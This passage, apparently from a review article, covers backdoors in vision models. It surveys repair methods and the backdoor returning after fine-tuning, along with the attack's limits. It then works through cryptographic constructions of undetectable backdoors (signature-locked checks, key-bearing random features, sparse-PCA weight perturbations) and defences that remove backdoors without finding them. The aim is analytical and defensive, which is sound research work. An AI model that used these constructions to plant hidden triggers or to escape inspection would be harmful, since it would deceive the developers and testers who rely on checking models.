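| Fine-Pruning | Released | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | Fine-tuned | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, clean teacher | Released | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, clean teacher | Fine-tuned | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned teacher | Released | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, pruned teacher | Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | ResNet-50, stage unclear | 99.9% | 81.5% |
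| Unlearning CLIP-Inspector's trigger | CLIP, fine-tuned | 2.2% | Not reported |

Pruning the fine-tuned model lowered its clean accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%, a drop that would lead any developer to want to train it further. Further training restored its accuracy to 92.4% but also raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 20.1% to 47.6%.

Ning and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2022, even when the defender knew the real trigger. Training their model on triggered images with correct labels disabled the backdoor, but then fine-tuning the model on clean images brought the backdoor back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a low ASR after a repair does not mean the backdoor's features are gone. A developer should therefore repeat any test after the last round of training.

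MIMIC worked best with a clean teacher. When it was applied to the fine-tuned model, the ASR after further training was 6.7%, not far above the 2.2% expected from a trigger that has no effect. But a developer who has a clean encoder can use that instead of repairing the backdoored one. The pruned teacher is more realistic, and the backdoor returned more strongly with it, although the results varied a lot between runs. The MIMIC results do not include clean accuracy, so the repair's effect on it is unknown.

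MARTINI reconstructs triggers and trains the model to resist them. It lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 62.0% without lowering the attack success rate (ASR). The paper describes the model as fine-tuned, but its starting accuracy and ASR exactly match those of the model before the hiding stage, so it is unclear which of the two was repaired.

Only the repair based on CLIP-Inspector reduced the ASR to chance without lowering accuracy. In Jindal and colleagues' own tests, the same kind of repair cut the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%. Jin and colleagues do not report what happened to their repaired CLIP models after more clean training, which is when the other repairs partly failed.

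### Limits of the attack

The attacker has to predict both the task and the target class. In the UC Merced test, the attacker used different photographs from the developer's but chose a class that both datasets contain. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks, and one of their tests shows that it can fail even when the tasks are similar. In that test, the attacker prepared a ResNet-18 for SVHN, a set of house numbers, and the developer used either SVHN or MNIST, which both contain the digits 0 to 9.

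| Developer fine-tunes on | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.4% | 45.2% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.2% | 1.1% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.4% | 0.04% |

The attack almost entirely stopped working when the images changed from photographed to handwritten digits, even though the classes were the same. The second row shows that the backdoor can fail on new images even in a model where fine-tuning has activated it. An attack may therefore fail if the attacker guesses the classes correctly but not the style of image.

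The developer's SVHN images in this test included the ones the attacker had used, so the first row does not come from separate data. The 54.1% for house numbers in the main results may have the same flaw, because its average ASR and clean accuracy match this test's to two decimal places.

Shared images can also weaken the attack. On RESISC, Jin and colleagues gave the developer correctly labelled copies of some of the images the attacker had poisoned. The ASR was 99.7% with no copies, averaged 46.7% with a quarter of them, and fell to zero with all of them. With a quarter, the results varied so much between runs that the average is a poor guide to any single model. An attacker who prepares with a popular public dataset risks this if the developer trains on the same one.

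The trigger is also sensitive to image quality. Adding noise to UC Merced photographs lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 74.1%, but the ASR fell much further, from 93.9% to 36.3%. All the tests added the trigger digitally, and a pattern this faint might not survive being printed and photographed.

The samples are small. A detector that misses all five models could still have a true detection rate of up to about 45%, because at that rate it would miss all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, CLIP-Inspector's five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. The evidence on adapters is even more limited. It comes from a single LoRA run, and Jin and colleagues did not compare their attack with Dormant Backdoor, which Li and colleagues tested mainly with LoRA.

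## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A backdoor that evades one detector is often visible to another, as in Mazeika and colleagues' competition, so neither attackers nor defenders have stayed ahead for long. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical test can find, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

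### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define undetectability by comparing an attacker's training procedure with an honest one. A tester receives a model from one of the two and has to say which. The test's advantage is

advantage = |P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)|

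A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it flags. If it flags 60% of backdoored models and 48% of clean ones, its advantage is 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a size parameter such as the length of a secret key. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n.

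In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while in the white-box version the tester also has the complete model, including every weight. A developer who has downloaded a network has white-box access, so white-box undetectability is the greater threat.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

The black-box construction works on any classifier. It adds a check that runs alongside the classifier and overrides its answer when the input contains a hidden code. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the image's pixel values into groups and chooses a secret pattern of odd and even. Each group passes if the number of ones among its lowest binary digits matches the pattern:

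| Group | Lowest digits | Number of ones | Secret pattern | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 3 (odd) | Odd | None |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 (odd) | Even | One digit |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 | 2 (even) | Odd | One digit |

With three groups, one image in eight passes by chance. With 128 groups, the chance is one in 2^128, so ordinary testing will almost certainly never find such an image. The attacker can still make any image pass by changing at most one pixel value per group by 1 on the 0–255 scale.

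Anyone who reads the weights of this version can find the secret pattern and use the backdoor. The full construction therefore replaces the pattern with a digital signature hidden in the image. The model checks the signature with a public key, and only the attacker has the private key needed to create one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. The proof needs only the standard assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

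Someone with the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but they may well notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it. Loading the weights into a standard ResNet-18 would also leave out any extra circuit, just as it would leave out Ma and colleagues' extra path, unless the attacker had built the check into the standard layers.

The check overrides the model's output, so replacing the head would remove the override. Goldwasser and colleagues do not consider this kind of reuse, but their argument also seems to apply to a check at the end of the feature extractor that replaces the input's features with those of a chosen image. Nobody without the private key could find an image that would trigger it.

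Fine-tuning may not remove the check either. Like a neuron that responds only to a trigger, the check can stay at zero on clean images, so its weights receive no gradient. It also takes the image as direct input, so changes in other layers do not affect it. Weight decay could still damage it.

### Random features with a hidden key

The white-box result covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random-number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the last layer. In the main example, random Fourier features, each hidden neuron computes

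cos(2π × (g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. The attacker picks a secret list of numbers, the key, and draws each g so that g·key is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. Here are two neurons with last-layer weights of 2 and −1:

| Neuron | g·x + b | Cosine | g·key | g·x + b with key added | Cosine |
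|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.31 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.31 |

The weighted sum goes from 1.31 to −1.31, so a two-class model gives the opposite answer. This works for almost any last-layer weights, so a developer who froze the random layer and trained a new head would inherit the backdoor. If the new head had more than two classes and added no constants, every score would change sign and the class that had the lowest score would win. The attacker could then cause errors but not choose the target class.

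The attacker's weight lists lie close to a stack of thin parallel sheets, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The sheets are visible only from the direction of the key. From other directions the weights look like ordinary random numbers, and the space has too many dimensions for a tester to try every direction. An efficient way to tell the attacker's weights from random ones would also solve a problem about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problem being hard.

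The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could demand proof that the training ran correctly on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also controlled the randomness. However, the trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who has both a triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

Neither result proves that a backdoor can be hidden in every trained convolutional network from a tester who has the weights. The signature construction works on any model but is proved undetectable only to testers who rely on queries. The random-feature construction is undetectable even to testers who inspect the weights, but it needs a hidden layer that stays random, and training changes the filters throughout a network such as ResNet-50. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether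 such a backdoor could survive training of the hidden layer. Both theorems concern specially built backdoors and do not show that a BadNets or BadEncoder backdoor is hard to find.

### The sparse backdoor of 2026

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box approach to networks that have already been trained. The proof relies on a problem called sparse PCA. A tester receives several lists of random numbers and must decide whether they are pure noise or vary more along one hidden direction that involves only a few positions in each list. Researchers believe that no efficient method can do this when the signal is below a certain strength.

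The attack changes only the fully connected layers. For the list of weights w leading into one neuron, the proof compares two versions:

clean reference = w + noise

backdoored = w + noise + ξ × s

Here, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number that differs from neuron to neuron. The attacker computes a faint trigger that makes the unchanged feature extractor produce features with a large component along s. The altered layers pass this signal on to the target class.

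The proof shows that any successful detector could be used to solve sparse PCA. Someone with a sparse PCA puzzle can scale its lists and add them to the original weights. The result is a clean reference model if the lists are pure noise and a backdoored model otherwise, so a detector that could tell the two apart would solve the puzzle. The guarantee is weaker than the 2022 one because, although the detector's advantage over guessing approaches zero as the layers get wider, the proof doesn't state how fast.

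The clean reference is a copy of the original model with noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept this copy because it behaves almost exactly like the original. In their tests, the two models' predictions matched on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. But a developer who has the publisher's original weights can reject any file with unexplained changes, without having to distinguish harmless noise from a backdoor.

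The team tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, running each combination of network and task ten times. They then fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images.

| Task and network | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Over 99% |
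| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| House numbers, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers, transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
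| Traffic signs, transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in every ResNet-18 but had almost no effect on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. On traffic signs, the attack success rate before fine-tuning varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Three trigger-inversion detectors had an average advantage of 0.12.

The ResNet-18 lost 7 to 9 points of clean accuracy, while the noise-only copies lost almost none. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore often tell the two apart, which should be impossible if the theorem described these networks. The likely reason is that the planted signal was too strong. The theorem measures its strength as the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise in each weight, and requires this to grow more slowly than

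k × √(log d ÷ t)

where k is the number of non-zero entries in s, d is the number of features and t is the number of altered neurons. For the ResNet-18 with ten classes, k is 22, d is 512 and t is 10, so the expression equals about 17. The strength in the tests was at least 419 × 22, or about 9,200.

The theorem describes what happens as layers get wider, so the formula does not give an exact limit for a network of a particular size. But at a strength of 9,200, the planted signal would make up about 95% of the squared change in the altered weights (9,200 ÷ (9,200 + 512)), all along one direction. A developer who subtracted the original weights could find that direction with a standard calculation. It is therefore unclear whether the proof applies to the models with high success rates.

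### Keeping only the convolutional layers

The sparse backdoor is in the layers that developers normally discard when they reuse a network. In the ResNet-18 and the transformer, the attack alters only the classifier head, so a developer who replaces the head keeps a feature extractor with its original weights. The ConvNet has two fully connected layers. If a developer kept only the first, the trigger would still produce the planted signal there, but the layer that links this signal to the target class would be gone.

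The attacker still has the trigger, which was computed to shift the features of the unaltered extractor. Choudhary and colleagues tested it on the original models, which combine the same extractor with an honest head. It moved only 0.9% to 2.8% of images to the target class in the ResNet-18, compared with 18.6% in the transformer on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% in the ConvNet on house numbers, although the last two figures varied a lot between runs. These percentages exclude images that the trigger pushed into other classes. The errors are an ordinary adversarial weakness.

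This proof therefore does not show that a backdoor in copied convolutional layers can be undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues say that networks without fully connected layers would need a different proof.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Fine-tuning and the other practical repairs also work without a detector, but they don't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

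The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs scattered at random. To compute 27 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three other results:

27 + 60 = 87

45 − 60 = 85 (modulo 100)

87 + 85 = 72 (modulo 100)

The answer is right, and an error planted at 27 + 45 does no harm because the program never received that question. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with 101 random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is right at least 99% of the time.

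Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some machine-learning tasks. If the true labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, a defender can correct the model's answer for one input at a time. For another group of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can build an entire clean model. These guarantees depend on the true labels and hold even if the suspect model has a backdoor, and the defender doesn't need access to its weights.

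Recognising photographs is not known to meet these conditions, because nobody knows how to work out whether a picture shows a stop sign from the labels of unrelated random pictures. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems in the future.

An alternative from the 2022 paper is to average the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. For outputs between −1 and 1, this guarantees

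change in output ≤ 3.84 × size of trigger ÷ σ

where σ is the amount of noise. With a trigger of size 1 and σ = 20, the output can change by at most 0.19. More noise gives stronger protection but lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. The guarantee also covers only how much the answer changes between similar inputs. An attacker who corrupts the model's answers for every image near a chosen one can make the average wrong too. The 2024 method avoids this by querying inputs that each look like a random draw from the data.

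### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks inputs while the model is in use. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a kind of input and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
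4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The trigger here is a single complete input, not a pattern that works on many images. It has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender would have no way to tell which one has the backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the suspect function to label a sample of random inputs, train a fresh function on them, and check whether the two functions agree on the input in question. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one with an altered answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

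How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 20, the defender in this example wins about 97% of the time. In general, the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. For a network with millions of weights, the VC dimension may be in the millions, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

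Christiano and colleagues also consider defences that run in a reasonable amount of time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. Some classes, such as decision trees, can be defended even faster than they can be learned. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a long series. If every yes-or-no pattern is equally likely, a given endpoint 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs get that deep, so the defender can flag those that do.

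The negative result concerns circuits, which can express almost any practical computation. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random and changes its output at x*. The wrong answer looks as random as the right one, and the scrambling hides the change, so an efficient defender can do little better than guess.

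Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. But Choudhary and colleagues say this kind of scrambling is still impractical, and a function with random-looking outputs is very different from a network trained to recognise images. An efficient defence for ordinary convolutional networks therefore remains possible.
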